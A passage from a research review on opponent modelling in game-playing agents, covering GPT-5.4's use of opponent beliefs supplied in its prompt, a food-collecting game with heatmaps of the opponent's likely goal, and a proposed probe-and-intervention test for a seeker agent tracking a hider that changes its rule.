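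GPT-5.4 may not have needed much reasoning to use the opponent's true belief. A hider that expects the seeker to go left will go right, so the seeker should go right. A seeker that expects the hider to go left will go left, so the hider should go right. In both roles, the best action is the one the opponent expects less. A model that learns this rule can use a supplied belief without tracking how the opponent formed it.

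The histories contained enough information to do better. In a separate set of 24 matches, a predictor trained specifically on such histories forecast the opponent's next action with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. Together with the supplied-belief result, this suggests that GPT-5.4's main difficulty was inference. In contrast, Sobotka and colleagues found that stating the opponent's strategy in the prompt did not consistently improve the payoffs of their older models.

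A belief can also affect an agent's actions without improving them. In another of Xie and colleagues' experiments, replacing true beliefs with shuffled ones changed 62 of 600 actions by a model trained with reinforcement learning, but the model chose the best action equally often with both. A researcher who checked only whether the belief influenced the model's actions would have counted this result as a success.

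*RevengeBench* (2026) applies the same logic to programs that play games. A language model receives either no information about a fixed opponent, a reconstruction of its code, or its actual code, and then writes a strategy to beat it. The results with the actual code show how much a perfect reconstruction could help. If even the actual code doesn't help the model win, the game is a poor test of opponent modelling.

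GPT-5.4 can act on a belief written in its prompt, but it might not act on an estimate it formed internally. Testing this requires a model with accessible activations.

### When predicting the opponent's goal helps

Petran and Edelkamp compared agents with and without an explicit opponent model in their food-collecting game. Both used a network that estimates the future reward from each move. The agents with an opponent model also received a heatmap of where the opponent was probably heading, which a separate transformer produced from up to 50 past observations.

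The agents trained against an opponent that heads for the nearest food unless it believes the agent is closer. The researchers then tested them, without further training, against this opponent and two others. One picks a food item at random and sticks with it. The other, a tracker, sees through the fog and, of the food items it can reach before the agent, heads for the one nearest the agent. In another test, the researchers set the heatmap to zero while the agent played.

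The table gives the advantage over agents without the heatmap, in food items per game. It covers a map with seven scattered items and a training method that worked well for both kinds of agent.

| Opponent | How far the agent sees | Advantage with heatmap | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 cells | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Familiar | 5 cells | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| New, random food | 2 cells | +0.31 | −0.37 |
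| New, random food | 5 cells | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| New, tracker | 2 cells | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| New, tracker | 5 cells | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Predicting the destination helped against opponents that preferred particular food items. It made little difference against the tracker, whose target depends on the agent's own position, which the agent already has. Against the familiar opponent, the agent collected 1.10 fewer items in thick fog when the heatmap was blanked, and 0.48 fewer in thinner fog, so it relied on the heatmap more when it could see less. On another map, the five items were close together, so losing a race for one mattered less, and both kinds of agent did almost equally well once training succeeded.

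With a different training method, which learns from one step of reward at a time, agents without the heatmap often learned poorly. On the crowded map in thick fog, agents with the heatmap had an advantage of 0.57 items against the familiar opponent, and the advantage was still 0.53 when the researchers blanked the heatmap during play. The predictor had helped the agent learn a better policy, but the trained agent hardly used the predictions during play. An agent with an opponent model can therefore outscore one without it for reasons unrelated to what it infers about its opponent during the game.

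The other results are also tentative, since they come from three training runs per condition and the advantage in thick fog against the new opponent that picks food at random varied by as much as its average. That opponent was new to the agent but had appeared in the predictor's training data. A blank heatmap never occurs in training, so it may disrupt the agent as well as remove information, and a heatmap from a different game would be a better control. The agents without a heatmap also had no access to the 50 past observations, which may explain part of their disadvantage. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both kinds of agent a map of where food and the opponent probably were, the advantage in thin fog fell from 0.96 items to 0.04, averaged over both training methods. In thick fog it fell from 0.90 to 0.60, so knowing probable positions could replace goal prediction only when the agent could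 see well.

### Tracking an estimate through a change of opponent

Behavioural tests can show that an agent adjusts to its opponent, but several internal mechanisms can produce the same adjustment. Probes and interventions can help distinguish these mechanisms, but they can't show that the agent plays better because it has information about its opponent. A combined test could change the opponent without warning and compare when the probe's estimate of the opponent and the agent's policy each change.

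Suppose a recurrent agent seeks a hider that is either a repeater or a switcher, as defined above. Before each new round, there is a 5% chance that the hider changes from one rule to the other without any signal. Let $p$ be the probability that it is currently a repeater. If the hider changes place, an ideal observer updates this to

$$p' = 0.05 + 0.9 \cdot \frac{0.2\,p}{0.2\,p + 0.8\,(1-p)} .$$

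The fraction applies Bayes' rule, and the other numbers allow for the hider changing its strategy before the next round. The seeker should search the hider's last place while $p$ is above one half and the other place when it is below. After a long run of repeats, $p$ settles at about 0.93. If the hider then changes place twice in a row, $p$ falls to 0.75 and then to 0.44, so an ideal seeker loses two rounds and then changes its policy.

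A seeker with no estimate of the hider could do the same by following the rule "after two losses in a row, try the opposite". Researchers can tell the two apart by overriding the seeker's moves. If they make it lose two rounds while the hider stays put, the ideal seeker shouldn't change its policy, but the rule-follower will. If they make it win two rounds while the hider changes place, only the ideal seeker should change its policy.

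Researchers should also check whether the agent looks only at the hider's last two choices. Suppose those choices are a change of place followed by a repeat. If a long run of repeats came before the change, $p$ is 0.88, but if the change ended a long run of changes, $p$ is 0.25, and the best reply is the opposite one.

Researchers would next train a probe to predict the hider's current rule from the agent's current activations, using separate matches that also include rule changes. Averaging activations from the start of the match, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did for partner speed, would make the probe's estimate lag behind the agent's. The researchers would also run an observation baseline on the same matches. For every round, they would record the probe's estimate and the agent's probability of searching the hider's previous hiding place.

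Because hiders break their own rule one time in five, some changes become obvious within two rounds and others take longer. If the agent acts on its estimate, its policy should take longer to change in matches where the estimate takes longer to cross one half.

| What happens after the hider's rule changes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimate and policy change together, with matching delays | The agent may be acting on the estimate |
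| Policy changes clearly before the estimate | The policy uses another route, and the probe may be reading its result |
| Estimate changes but policy doesn't | The agent encodes the rule without using it |
| Policy changes but estimate doesn't | The agent follows its payoffs, or the probe misses what it uses |

Even if the estimate and the policy change after exactly the same delay, this is only a correlation, because the same surprising moves could change each separately. To test for a causal link, researchers could edit the activations in every round after the hider's rule changes, keeping the probe's output at 0.93. If the agent relies on this estimate, it should keep searching where the hider last hid and keep losing, whereas random edits of the same size shouldn't delay its adjustment to the new rule.

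The agent's behaviour after the editing stops also helps show whether the edited activations were its only record of the hider's rule. If they were, the agent should need about two more changes of place before it adapts. If it adapts immediately, it must have been storing evidence about the hider somewhere the edit didn't reach.
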